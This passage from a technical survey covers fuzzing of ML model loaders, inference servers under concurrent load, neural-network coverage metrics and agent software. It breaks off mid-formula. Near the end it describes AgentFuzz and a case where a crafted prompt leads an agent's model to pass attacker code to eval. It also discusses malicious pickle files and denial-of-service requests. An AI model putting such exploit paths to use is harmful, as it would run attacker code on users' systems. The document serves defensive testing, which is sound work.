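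A structure-aware fuzzer represents the file as a set of fields, changes one or two of them, and writes out a file that is otherwise consistent. The most useful fields to change are lengths, offsets, counts and type numbers, because the loader uses them to decide how much memory to reserve and where to read. Crucible, an open-source fuzzer for GGUF, can start from a minimal valid file and reset the counts in the header to match the tensors and metadata in the file.

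Checksums need similar repairs. The GGUF format has no checksum, but the URL for uploading a file to Ollama includes a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. A harness that tests Ollama over the network has to recompute this hash after every mutation.

The following generic harness, in simplified Python, tests a loader with one small tensor:

```
N = 16                                # 16 four-byte numbers = 64 bytes
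SIZES   = [0, 1, N-1, N, N+1, 2**31, 2**32, 2**62 + N, 2**63 - 1]
OFFSETS = [0, 32, 64, 96, 2**63, 2**64 - 32]

def test_one(fuzz_bytes):
    choose = Chooser(fuzz_bytes)      # turns raw bytes into choices
    f = valid_file(elements=N)        # correct header, names and counts
    f.tensor.size   = choose.one_of(SIZES)
    f.tensor.offset = choose.one_of(OFFSETS)
    raw = f.write()                   # keeps the two chosen values

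    try:
        model = load(raw)             # code under test
    except InvalidFile:
        return                        # a clean refusal is correct

    if f.tensor.offset + 4 * f.tensor.size > 64:
        fail("accepted a tensor that runs past the end of the data")
    convert(model)                    # use the weights, under a sanitizer
```

The values cluster around limits where programmers make mistakes, such as the true size, the numbers just above and below it, and the largest 32-bit and 64-bit integers. Python's integers don't overflow, so the harness's own check gives the right answer even for 2⁶² + 16. A real harness would also let the fuzzer choose arbitrary values and change several tensors at once.

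The harness also has to use the model after parsing its file. In Ollama's case, the parser accepted the malicious file and the invalid read happened later, during conversion, so a fuzzer that only parsed files would have missed it.

More candidates for boundary values come from oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), a mailing list post about six flaws that a code audit found in llama.cpp's GGUF readers. The C++ reader rejects a tensor with more than four dimensions, but the Python reader had no limit, so a file declaring about four billion dimensions made it try to read roughly 32 GB. The advisory rates the lack of a limit on alignment values as critical, though the overflow it describes occurs only on 32-bit systems, which are too small for most large models. Since the two readers differ on dimensions, a fuzzer could also use them as another oracle by giving both the same file and reporting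 any case where only one accepts it.

A tiny file can declare 500 billion four-byte numbers, and a loader that reserves memory before reading them will try to allocate two terabytes. This is a real bug, but it can repeatedly stop the fuzzer and keep it from finding others. Crucible's *Specialized Harnesses* describes a filter that rejects files with more than 10,000 tensors or metadata entries before they reach the loader. The filter keeps the fuzzer running but hides any bug that needs larger counts, so it makes sense to run a separate harness without the filter and with a strict memory limit.

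Crucible's guide also explains how to test an old version of llama.cpp that has a known vulnerability. This is an easy way to check a new harness. If the harness misses the known bug, then finding no bugs in the current version is weak evidence that there are none.

### Ollama's overflow between Go and C++

Ventuzelo and Benazzouz explain that their team at FuzzingLabs found an overflow in Ollama before Pwn2Own 2025 while fuzzing it with malformed GGUF files and manifests, which list the parts of a model. Ollama's Go code accepted an oversized metadata field and passed it to the C++ inference engine. The engine relied on the Go code to have checked the field, and copied it into a fixed-size structure with strcpy, a C function that copies until it reaches a zero byte, regardless of the space available. The extra bytes overwrote neighbouring memory.

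The harness had to pass the file through both the Go and the C++ code. A test of the Go code alone would probably have found nothing, since Go handles long strings safely. Testing only the C++ code could have found the overflow, but a developer might have dismissed it, arguing that Go would never send such a long value.

The team found the bug four weeks before the contest, but two weeks later Ollama's developers removed it during their rewrite without announcing a security fix. The team had already found seven vulnerabilities in Ollama during an audit between October 2024 and February 2025. One of them let a malicious model registry send a small compressed file that expanded until the server ran out of memory.

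### Continuous fuzzing of llama.cpp and safetensors

Google's OSS-Fuzz fuzzes llama.cpp continuously, but its coverage of the model loader was poor in April 2026. OpenSSF's *Fuzz introspector* (2026), an automatic report on the code each harness reaches, lists six harnesses for the project, four of which are relevant here.

| Harness | Share of reachable functions it ran | Ran the GGUF parser |
|---|---|---|
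| fuzz_load_model | 5.53% | No |
| fuzz_structured | 5.53% | No |
| fuzz_inference | 22.75% | Yes |
| fuzz_json_to_grammar | 76.3% | No, it tests other code |

The harness named for loading models stopped before most of the loading code and never ran any code in the GGUF parser's main file. Someone who knew only that OSS-Fuzz covered llama.cpp would have had far too much confidence in the loader. The low coverage may also help explain why people kept finding flaws in the parser by other means, including the audit in May. New reports were still appearing in September, when OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) listed a malformed-input failure in a GGUF reading function.

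safetensors appears to have no OSS-Fuzz project. It did have an early outside review, and Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) records that two consultants spent a week on the library using both static and dynamic testing. The format is much simpler than GGUF, and the official reader is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, so the need for continuous fuzzing is smaller. Readers in C or C++ need it more.

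### Python loaders

Many loaders have a Python interface on top of C or C++ code. Atheris, a fuzzer based on libFuzzer, can test both layers together. It measures Python coverage by adding recording code to the program's bytecode, the form that Python runs. Developers can compile the C and C++ parts with coverage measurement and AddressSanitizer. Atheris reports a failure when Python code raises an uncaught exception or when a sanitizer stops the program. A loader's harness therefore has to catch the exceptions the loader is supposed to raise for bad files, or the fuzzer will report every correct rejection as a bug.

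*Python Fuzzing for Trustworthy Machine Learning Frameworks* (Yegorov, Kobrin and colleagues, 2024) describes Sydr-Fuzz, a system that combines Atheris with tools for reducing the corpus and sorting crashes. The researchers tested library versions that are now several years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Each run used four processor cores and ended after 24 hours, or sooner if an hour passed without new coverage.

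| Library | What the harness called | Crashes | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 1.13 | torch.jit.load, which opens a saved model | 345 | 2 |
| h5py 3.8.0 | The function that opens an HDF5 file | 190 | 1 |
| TensorFlow 2.11 | Functions for images, audio, strings and others | 0 | 0 |

All three bugs were in C or C++ code underneath the Python interface. The two PyTorch bugs were in FlatBuffers, a library that PyTorch uses to read structured data, and the third was in the HDF5 library. Yegorov and colleagues also found all three by fuzzing the C and C++ code directly, so testing through Python had no clear advantage for these bugs. TensorFlow did not crash, but this is only weak evidence of its safety because the harnesses covered only selected functions in short runs.

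### Scanners, and why fuzzing can't make pickle safe

Fuzzing can find bugs in the code that reads pickle files, such as a crash on a malformed instruction. But a pickle that runs a shell command is a valid file, and a loader that runs the command is working as designed. A malicious pickle would therefore still work even if developers fixed every crash a fuzzer could find.

Scanners try to recognise malicious files before anyone loads them. A simple scanner reads a pickle's instructions without running them and looks for calls to dangerous functions. This catches careless attackers, but Python and its libraries contain a great many functions, and an attacker needs only one dangerous function that the scanner doesn't look for. The *Empirical Study* cites an August 2025 report by the security company Protect AI, based on scans of 4.47 million model versions, that identifies threats existing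 tools miss. These include backdoors specific to TensorFlow and "archive slip", in which a file in an archive has a path that leads outside the folder where it should be unpacked. Protect AI sells model security tools, so this isn't a neutral test. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes scanners as a broad area for future research.

Fuzzing is also useful for testing the scanners. A harness could generate pickles that each try to create a harmless marker file through a different chain of functions, then scan each pickle and load it in an isolated virtual machine. Any pickle that passes the scan but creates the marker reveals a gap in the scanner. A long run that finds no gaps would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that none remain.

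It is safer to avoid pickle files from strangers. If an old model exists only as a pickle, an engineer can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine that holds no credentials. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's standard loading function has by default refused any function or type outside an approved list. Because the loader now has this rule, a fuzzer can test whether a malicious file can break it.

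## Fuzzing inference servers under concurrent load

An inference engine serves many clients at once, and some of its bugs appear only when their requests overlap. A fuzzer that sends one request at a time will miss these bugs. In 2026 researchers began fuzzing streams of overlapping requests and found that one client's valid requests can crash the engine or leave other clients without a reply. They also reported that such requests can change the answers other clients receive, but that finding is disputed.

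### What requests share

| Shared part | What it does | How one request can harm another |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Runs several requests through the model together | Bad bookkeeping can write one request's results over another's |
| KV cache | Stores intermediate results in GPU memory | The engine can hand out a block that another request still needs |
| Prefix reuse | Lets prompts with the same opening share stored results | One bad write affects every request with that opening |
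| Adapters | Customise one model for different customers | The engine can lose track of which adapters it has loaded |
| Scheduler | Chooses which requests advance at each step | One costly request can delay everyone's next step |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. A server can keep one base model in memory and apply a different adapter to each customer's requests, which is much cheaper than running a separate model for each. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA.

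The attacker in this section is an ordinary API client who chooses the text and settings of each request, when to send it, whether to cancel it and, on some services, which adapter to use. The client can't see the server's internal state or pick a particular victim. Unlike an attacker exploiting the ShadowMQ deserialization flaws in the same engines, the client doesn't need to reach an internal socket.

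### How the KV cache goes wrong

The KV cache's blocks all sit in one large buffer of GPU memory. The engine counts how many requests are using each block and keeps a block table, which records where each request's data is. Before each step it copies the table to the GPU, where kernels use the copy to find the data. When two prompts start with the same words, both requests' entries point to the same block, and neither may write to it.

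*KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is effectively a memory allocator, with the same kinds of bugs, and describes three real examples.

| Engine | What the engine did wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Moved a request's writing position back into a shared block | Both requests, and later ones with the same opening, read altered data |
| SGLang | Freed a block that the prefix cache still listed, then gave it to a new request | A later request that reused the cached opening read the new request's data |
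| vLLM | Reloaded only some of a prompt's saved blocks but marked them all as ready | The request read whatever an unloaded block had held before |

Memory sanitizers don't detect these bugs because the whole KV cache is a single allocation, and every access in the table is to a valid address inside it. NVIDIA's initcheck tool can also miss reads of unfilled memory, because it treats a block as filled once any request has written to it, even after the engine reassigns the block to another request.

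Cheong and colleagues collected 29 bugs of this type from the histories of vLLM (seven bugs) and SGLang (22). In one of the vLLM bugs, the empty rows that pad a batch to a standard size wrote into blocks belonging to live requests. When the researchers replayed this bug, 30 of 64 outputs differed from those of the repaired version, and the server reported no error.

### How many bugs don't crash the engine

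Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs that developers of five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp, had dealt with by December 2024. Over 35% had symptoms other than a crash. The 929 bugs include installation and model conversion bugs, which nearly always cause crashes. Of the 664 bugs that appeared while the engine was starting up or serving requests, 301 (45%) did not cause crashes. The most common non-crash symptom was wrong or unexpected output, with 121 cases.

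Concurrency problems accounted for only 39 cases and faulty cache management for 11. These are probably underestimates, because the study counts only bugs that someone noticed, reported and closed, and a user who gets a fluent wrong answer is likely to blame the model. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites another analysis, of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, which found that existing tests had missed most of the bugs.

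Liu and colleagues also found that people most often recognised bad output by garbled characters, followed by meaningless text, output that differed between settings that should give the same result, abnormal length and repetition. A fuzzer can check for garbled text or endless repetition with little computation. But if a cache fault turns one plausible answer into another, the fuzzer can detect it only by comparing the output with a second run.

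### How GRIEF works

GRIEF (Greybox Inference Engine Fuzzer) makes that comparison. It began as a project in an advanced course, and doctoral student Yunze Zhao led the work, according to the University of Maryland's *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (July 2026). Zhao's team tested vLLM and SGLang.

Each input to GRIEF is a trace, a list of requests and other events with the time of each. Here is an invented example.

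| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Client A sends a 200-token prompt |
| 3 ms | Client B sends a prompt with the same first 100 tokens |
| 40 ms | Client A disconnects |
| 41 ms | Client C sends a long prompt that uses an adapter |

GRIEF can mutate a trace by changing its timing, for example by moving C's prompt to 39 ms so that it arrives just before A disconnects. It can also add, remove or alter an event, or splice part of one trace into another. Every request stays valid, so the engine doesn't reject it on arrival.

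GRIEF uses response times and KV cache events, such as block allocation and release, to decide which traces to keep. It adds traces that produce unusual delays or cache activity to the corpus for further mutation. Code coverage is a poor guide here because the engine may run the same code whichever request arrives first.

GRIEF checks for five signs of a bug: a crash, a hang, a severe slowdown, inconsistent cache events and a changed answer. It replays suspicious traces under controlled conditions to confirm that the problem recurs. Replay matters more here than in ordinary fuzzing because a server under load can be slow for reasons unrelated to the trace.

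The abstract of the May paper on GRIEF reports 15 vulnerabilities, but the paper's results table adds up to 13. Engine developers had confirmed ten. The university's July statement raises the total to 16 and the number of CVEs from two to four, with the same ten confirmed.

### Telling a fault from rounding

A changed answer is the hardest of the five signs to interpret. Even at temperature 0, where the engine always picks the most likely next token, the same prompt can produce different text when it is processed alongside different requests. The batch size can change which GPU kernel the engine uses, and therefore how results are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the engine picks.

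GRIEF therefore checks log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. A simple check of this kind runs the victim's prompt alone and then again alongside other requests, and finds the first position where the outputs differ. Let *a* be the token from the solo run and *b* the token from the concurrent run. Using the probabilities *p* from the solo run,

gap = ln *p*(*a*) − ln *p*(*b*)

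Suppose the solo run gave *a* a probability of 0.412 and *b* a probability of 0.409. Their log-probabilities differ by about 0.007. Rounding could easily reverse their order, so the difference between the runs is probably benign.

Now suppose *a* had a probability of 0.97 and *b* only 0.0004. The gap is about 7.8, so *a* was more than 2,400 times as likely as *b*. Rounding would hardly ever produce *b* here, so the concurrent run probably used the wrong data. A tester might set the threshold at 1, or a probability ratio of about 2.7.

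The check has to use the first difference. After that point the two runs are continuing different texts, so large gaps are normal even if a near-tie caused the split.

A small gap doesn't rule out an engine fault, though, because corrupted data can also tip a near-tie. A fuzzer that ignores all near-ties will miss faults with small effects. Some differences between batches also aren't random. *Vosti* (2026) found that in both vLLM and SGLang, the calculation method in one widely used attention kernel depends partly on a length limit covering the whole batch. Other requests in the batch can therefore change a request's results without any of its data leaking or getting lost.

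### Wrong answers on school mathematics, and a disputed CVE

Zhao's team tested the effect of one suspected cache fault using Qwen3-8B. The victim's prompts came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers, and from a harder version of it. The team ran each prompt alone, then alongside a normal request, then alongside a request that triggered the suspected fault, with ten trials of each. They withheld the details of the trigger.

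In one problem, a woman gets 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The model correctly answered 87 when the request ran alone. When it ran alongside the trigger, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. In another example, the model gave a wrong answer of 3,200 before any reasoning, then worked out the correct answer, 1,240. A third example is less convincing as a wrong answer because the model did reach the correct result, 20. It then kept rechecking until it ran out of space, and the scoring program picked up 40, a number from an intermediate step. When the requests ran alongside a normal request instead of the trigger, the answers were the same as when they ran alone.

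This suspected fault is CVE-2026-7141. Its public record has changed a good deal since April:

- The original report, by Zyz3366 (2026), in *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, claimed that vLLM reuses cache blocks without clearing them, so one user's conversation could appear word for word in another's reply.
- In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-7141*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, recommended a patch.
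- By 25 August, the record reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) marked the flaw as disputed and stated that the patch had not fixed it. An unnamed third party suggested that the differences could be ordinary rounding, caused by vLLM grouping requests into batches of different shapes.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), last modified on 28 October, still lists the dispute and gives a severity of 2.9 out of 10.

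The experiments fit either explanation. The wrong answers recurred while normal traffic had no effect, which seems to point to a fault. But replaying the same schedule may also produce the same batch shapes, and therefore the same rounding, every time. When Zhao's team replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, the victim's wrong output stayed identical to the last bit. This makes it unlikely that the victim was reading the trigger's leftover data, though it might have been reading stale data from elsewhere.

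The published outputs also give some support to the rounding explanation. In the problem about baby outfits, the good and bad answers are identical until one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2". The first difference in the other two examples is also a harmless choice of wording, where near-ties are common. On this evidence, rounding is at least as likely as a cache fault.

Two tests could help find the cause of the wrong answers. The first is to run vLLM in its batch-invariant mode, which makes results independent of the batch. If the wrong answers persisted, rounding differences between batches would not be the cause. The second is to watch the cache blocks while replaying the trace.

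The university's statement reports that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. The experiments on CVE-2026-7141 show changed answers but no leaked text, and Zhao's team writes that the bug doesn't behave like direct text leakage.

### One client starving eight others

The evidence that one client can slow down others is much stronger. Zhao's team ran eight victim clients against a vLLM server, then added one attacking client. The attacker repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, waiting for each to finish before sending the next. The team measured time to first token, the delay before a reply begins.

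| Phase | Victim requests that received a first token | Median time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 ms |
| During (47 minutes) | 16 | 18.8 s |
| After | 3,552 | 12.2 ms |

The median rose by a factor of about 1,550. This understates the damage because it covers only the 16 requests that got a reply. After those, the victims received no replies until the attack stopped. The server stayed up throughout and reported no errors.

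The attacker's requests added CPU work to the loop that drives the engine for all clients, and the operating system repeatedly took that loop off the processor. Other clients' requests were therefore delayed even though the GPU was sometimes idle, whereas a computationally heavy request normally delays others by keeping the GPU busy. The engine's scheduler stops whenever the loop does, so it can't share time fairly between clients during those pauses.

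A limit on simultaneous requests would not have stopped this attack, which used only one at a time. The operator would need to limit the settings that make a request take a lot of engine time, or count the engine time each client uses against a quota. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) also identifies the scheduler as the weak point, finding that very long replies alone barely delay other users.

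The size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. The server ran a model with only half a billion weights on an H100 GPU, so each step took very little GPU time and extra CPU work mattered more than usual. However, this setup also rules out an overloaded server as the cause of the result.

### A crash from valid requests

GRIEF crashed SGLang in about two minutes, using fewer than 200 traces. The trace that caused the crash had 53 events and combined a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths and a burst of requests for several adapters. SGLang handled each of these conditions in isolation, but when they were combined, the scheduler's list of active adapters stopped matching the adapters the engine had loaded. An internal check detected the mismatch and stopped the server.

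Replaying the trace on a fresh server caused the same crash in about ten seconds. An operator would have trouble finding the cause from the logs, which showed mostly successful replies just before the crash. GRIEF records each event and its timing, so a developer can reproduce the crash and remove events one by one to find which ones are needed to trigger it.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) appears to describe this crash, since it lists the same version of SGLang, the same adapter component and the same kind of failure. It rates the severity as low, at 2.9. That seems too low if a company serves many customers from one process, because all of them lose service when it stops. As of 22 July, the project had not yet accepted the proposed fix.

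Prompts within a single request can also interfere with each other. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* describes a flaw in how vLLM handles prompts supplied as ready-made tensors, an optional feature. An earlier fix had added a safety check that temporarily turned on a process-wide setting. vLLM processed several such prompts in one request concurrently, so the check for one prompt could restore the setting while the check for another still relied on it, which could let an invalid tensor through. Testing each prompt separately would not have revealed the flaw, which was fixed in version 0.26.0.

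### Watching the cache blocks directly

GRIEF detects most cache bugs by their effects. KVGuard, the tool that Cheong and colleagues built, looks for the bad access itself. For every cache block, it keeps a small record of which requests may read or write the block and which parts of it the current owner has filled. It then makes five checks:

1. When the engine allocates, shares or frees a block, is that allowed?
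2. Does the block table list only blocks that the request holds?
3. Does the GPU's copy of the table match the original?
4. When a GPU kernel looks up a block, does it use the right row and stay within it?
5. When it reads or writes the data, does the request have permission, and has someone filled the part it reads?

KVGuard detected all 29 historical bugs and raised no alarms on the repaired versions. It also found eight new bugs, three in vLLM and five in SGLang. In one, the engine freed a cancelled request's blocks while another machine was still copying them. Most of the historical bugs had no visible effect when the researchers replayed them. Two of the new ones currently have no effect because the GPU kernels ignore the bad entries, but Cheong and colleagues still count them as bugs because a later change to a kernel could make them harmful.

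KVGuard has been suggested as an oracle for GRIEF. GRIEF generates unusual schedules, and KVGuard can detect violations that don't change the output. Of the 37 bugs, 23 show up only in checks 3 to 5, and a fuzzer that tracks block allocation and release would miss them. KVGuard would also be a direct way to investigate CVE-2026-7141, because check 5 looks for reads of data left over from another request.

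KVGuard is fast enough to use while fuzzing. On a model with 14 billion weights, it increased the time per output token by an average of 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. It slows small models more, which testers prefer for fuzzing because they run faster. On a one-billion-weight model under light load, KVGuard roughly doubled vLLM's time per token, from 1.7 to 3.5 ms, while NVIDIA's memcheck raised it to 194 ms. With long prompts on the same model, KVGuard made SGLang up to 10.8 times slower. Any slowdown also changes the timing of events, so a tester should replay suspicious traces both with and without KVGuard.

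KVGuard doesn't catch every mix-up between requests. The prefix cache identifies text by its hash, so if two different texts have the same hash, the engine may share a block between them. KVGuard would not report this, because every access would have permission.

### Testing guesses that the engine takes back

Many engines speed up generation with speculative decoding. A faster method proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. A correct implementation doesn't change the probability of any reply. But the engine has to undo everything that depended on a rejected token, and a bug can leave some of it in place.

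Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*, confirmed two causes of such errors in Transformers and llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp. In one case, a rule meant to enforce a minimum reply length counted guessed tokens that the model had not yet accepted, so it could let a reply end too early.

This problem calls for a different oracle from GRIEF's. When the engine chooses tokens at random, two correct runs can give different replies, so comparing one reply with another is useless. Ding and colleagues' tester, BADC, draws many replies with speculation on and off, and compares how often particular outcomes occur:

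difference = (lowest plausible rate with speculation) − (highest plausible rate without it)

BADC reports a failure when the difference exceeds 1 percentage point for any outcome chosen in advance. For example, if replies end early at least 12% of the time with speculation and at most 3% of the time without it, the difference is at least 9 percentage points. For one selected prompt on a trained model, the researchers measured a difference of at least 60 percentage points in how the reply began.

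The method needs many samples. The main study drew 17.8 million samples, which was feasible only because most of its models were tiny, with vocabularies of seven to ten tokens. The more elaborate parts of BADC don't seem to improve detection. A standard statistical test on the full replies detected each kind of bug at least as often, and choosing configurations by reasoning about likely faults worked no better than choosing them at random.

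### What reliable comparison costs

These comparisons would be easier if the engine always gave the same answer to the same prompt. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, a fuzzer could treat any difference as a bug. *CoRun* (2026) describes vLLM's test of this mode. The test runs 32 prompts one at a time and then all together, and requires identical tokens and log-probabilities. It covers at most eight tokens per prompt, so a fuzzer could extend it with longer replies, cancellations and mixed adapters.

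Batch-invariant GPU kernels are slower than the standard ones. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in throughput when one request in a batch needed reproducible results, because every other request in the batch also had to use the slower kernels. A test server can tolerate that. The more serious drawback for testing is that batch-invariant mode replaces some of the kernels that normally serve customers, so tests in this mode miss any bugs in the originals. It makes sense to fuzz in both modes, comparing outputs exactly in batch-invariant mode and checking log-probabilities in normal mode.

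Without exact comparison, someone has to investigate the alarms. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang and found that about 19% came purely from limited numerical precision, with no mistake in the code's logic. One real error cut Gemma 3's score on a standard test by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found it.

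Their tool, Ekka, uses language models to match up the parts of two implementations, then compares the intermediate results of each part. It measures the error as

*R* = ‖*X*T − *Y*‖ / (‖*X*R − *Y*‖ + *ε*)

Here *X*T is the result from the engine under test, *X*R is that from a trusted implementation at the same low precision, and *Y* is that implementation's result at full precision. The bars measure the overall size of a difference, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If rounding alone moves the trusted result by 0.02 and the engine's result is off by 0.03, *R* is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the engine's result is off by 0.9 instead, *R* is 45. Ekka looks for the first part of the model where *R* rises and stays high.

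Ekka identified the right cause on its first attempt in 80% of benchmark cases, at about $30 per case. A fuzzer can produce hundreds of alarms overnight, so running Ekka on all of them would be expensive, and a log-probability check should come first. Ekka concentrates on the model's code and GPU kernels, so it would be less help with a scheduling fault.

Fuzzers have tested very little of this software under concurrent load. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) surveyed 200 inference engines, and GRIEF has tested two, mainly with a small model and one GPU. Large services spread each model over many GPUs and often process the prompt on one machine and generate the reply on another, moving the KV cache between them. Two of the eight new bugs KVGuard found were in that kind of transfer, so it is a good target to fuzz next.

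## Fuzzing trained models and the agent software around them

Fuzzers can also test a trained model by searching for inputs that make it answer badly. Bad answers are hard to detect, because they don't cause a crash and often nobody has settled what the right answer is. Code coverage doesn't help guide the search, because almost every input runs the same code. Fuzzing has produced clearer security results on agents, programs that turn a model's output into commands, database queries or file paths.

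### Why code coverage doesn't work on a model

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) points out that the branches in the code for these calculations depend mostly on the size of the matrices, not on the values in them. A photo of a cat and a photo of a truck therefore take much the same path through the program. In *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a single random input ran 100% of the code for most of the systems tested. An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer would keep that input and discard nearly every later one.

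### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold *t*, which the tester chooses. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network whose coverage is 4/6, or 0.67, with a threshold of 0, but only 1/6, or 0.17, with a threshold of 0.75.

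DeepXplore takes several models trained for the same task and adjusts an input, step by step, to make them disagree while activating neurons that earlier inputs did not. The disagreement is a differential oracle, like the CPU–GPU comparisons used to test libraries. On a laptop, it produced about one input per second that made the models disagree. In one case, a steering model correctly turned left on a photo of a road, but turned right, into the guard rail, when the photo was slightly darker.

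TensorFuzz brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. Odena and Goodfellow decided against neuron coverage because it approaches its maximum too quickly. They cite an earlier finding that 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly all the neurons in a digit classifier, which would leave a fuzzer with almost no new coverage to find. TensorFuzz instead records a layer's outputs as a list of numbers and keeps an input only if its list is far enough from all earlier ones.

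TensorFuzz was tested on a digit classifier trained with a deliberately badly written loss calculation. No image in the dataset caused a numerical error, but the fuzzer quickly found images that produced NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero).

*DeepHunter* (2018) combined the fuzzing loop with mutations meant to preserve an input's meaning, and offered six coverage measures as feedback. It also detected defects that appeared when engineers quantized a model for another platform.

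### The case against neuron coverage, and the replies

Neuron coverage is useful for finding faults only if tests that activate more neurons also find more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues checked this by adding the goal of activating more neurons to two standard attack algorithms. The attacks produce adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model answer wrongly, and the researchers counted these as faults. Across eight models and 2,095 test suites, only two of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and fault-finding, while 33 showed a negative one. More coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

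*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that earlier studies looked more promising because their search for adversarial examples, rather than high coverage, probably found the faults.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found much the same in language models. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it misclassified. Adding the misclassified set raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding the other set.

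One coverage measure counts neurons pushed outside their usual range. In models that generate text one token at a time, such as Llama 2, harmless changes raised it by 0.216 and harmful changes by 0.221. The difference was statistically significant but too small to help a tester. Coverage mostly responded to new inputs, whether or not the model got them wrong. It measured variety better, tracking how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations.

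Some defenders of neuron coverage think the mistake is counting neurons one at a time. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) propose NLC, which measures how much the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together. They report that NLC correlates with both the variety of a test suite and its ability to reveal faults.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. NLC's designers ignore inputs that lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has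 no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

A better defence is that most of these studies count only adversarial examples as faults. *NPC* (2022) replaced some correctly classified test inputs with ordinary ones that the model got wrong, and neuron coverage rose with the number of errors, which it didn't always do with adversarial examples. But inputs that a model gets wrong may be unusual, and Ren and colleagues' results suggest that coverage would rise for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues recommend testing coverage measures against mistakes developers really make, such as errors in model code or badly chosen training settings.

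Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless. On this evidence, neuron coverage is a reasonable way to check that a test set is varied, but a poor way to estimate how many faults remain.

### A metamorphic test, step by step

A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know how two answers should be related, and a metamorphic oracle checks that relationship. An example from Ren and colleagues works well as such a test: a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and the tester checks that a one-letter typo doesn't change its answer.

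| Change to the questions | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not equivalent | Starting point |
| "How" becomes "Htow" | Not equivalent | Pass |
| "medicine" becomes "medicwne" | Equivalent | Failure |

A fuzzer can try thousands of typos automatically because nobody has to label the altered questions. But the rule that a typo shouldn't change the model's answer is sometimes wrong. Changing "now" to "not" is a one-letter typo, but it can reverse a sentence's meaning, in which case the model would be right to change its answer. A model also passes the test if it gives the same wrong answer before and after the change.

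When a model writes free text, the tester has to compare conclusions instead of exact wording. The tester should first repeat the unchanged prompt several times, because differences in batching alone can change a reply.

### When a model's answer becomes a command

An agent sends the user's request to a model along with instructions about the available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, and the agent runs that tool. If a user asks for 1 + 1, for example, the model might reply with the name of a calculator tool and the text "1+1". If the calculator passes that text to eval, a Python function that runs text as code, a user could get the agent to run other code too.

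Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a flaw like this in a popular agent's document search tool, described in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*. If the search text contained the label "source_doc", the tool passed whatever came after the colon to eval. An attacker only had to request a search that would use this tool and include the label and some code in the search text. The model copied the text into its reply, and the agent ran the code.

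An ordinary fuzzer would have little chance of finding this flaw. Flipping bytes in a prompt produces nonsense, which wouldn't lead the model to call the right tool. Static analysis also has trouble because the agent selects tools at runtime, so the code may contain no visible link between the request and the dangerous function.

Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz, which works backwards from the dangerous functions:

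1. It finds every call to a function on a list of dangerous ones, such as those that run code, query a database or fetch a web address, and traces which functions lead to it.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes a prompt that should make the agent use them.
3. AgentFuzz sends the prompt to the agent, records which functions run and scores the result.
4. It picks a high-scoring prompt and changes it. One method rewrites the request so that the agent chooses the right tool. The other uses a solver to work out what the tool's argument must contain, such as "source_doc", and puts that into the matching part of the prompt.
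5. Once a prompt reaches the dangerous function, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test command. The oracle reports a vulnerability if that command arrives at the function intact.

The score takes the place of code coverage in deciding which prompts to develop further:

*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5*D* − *P*

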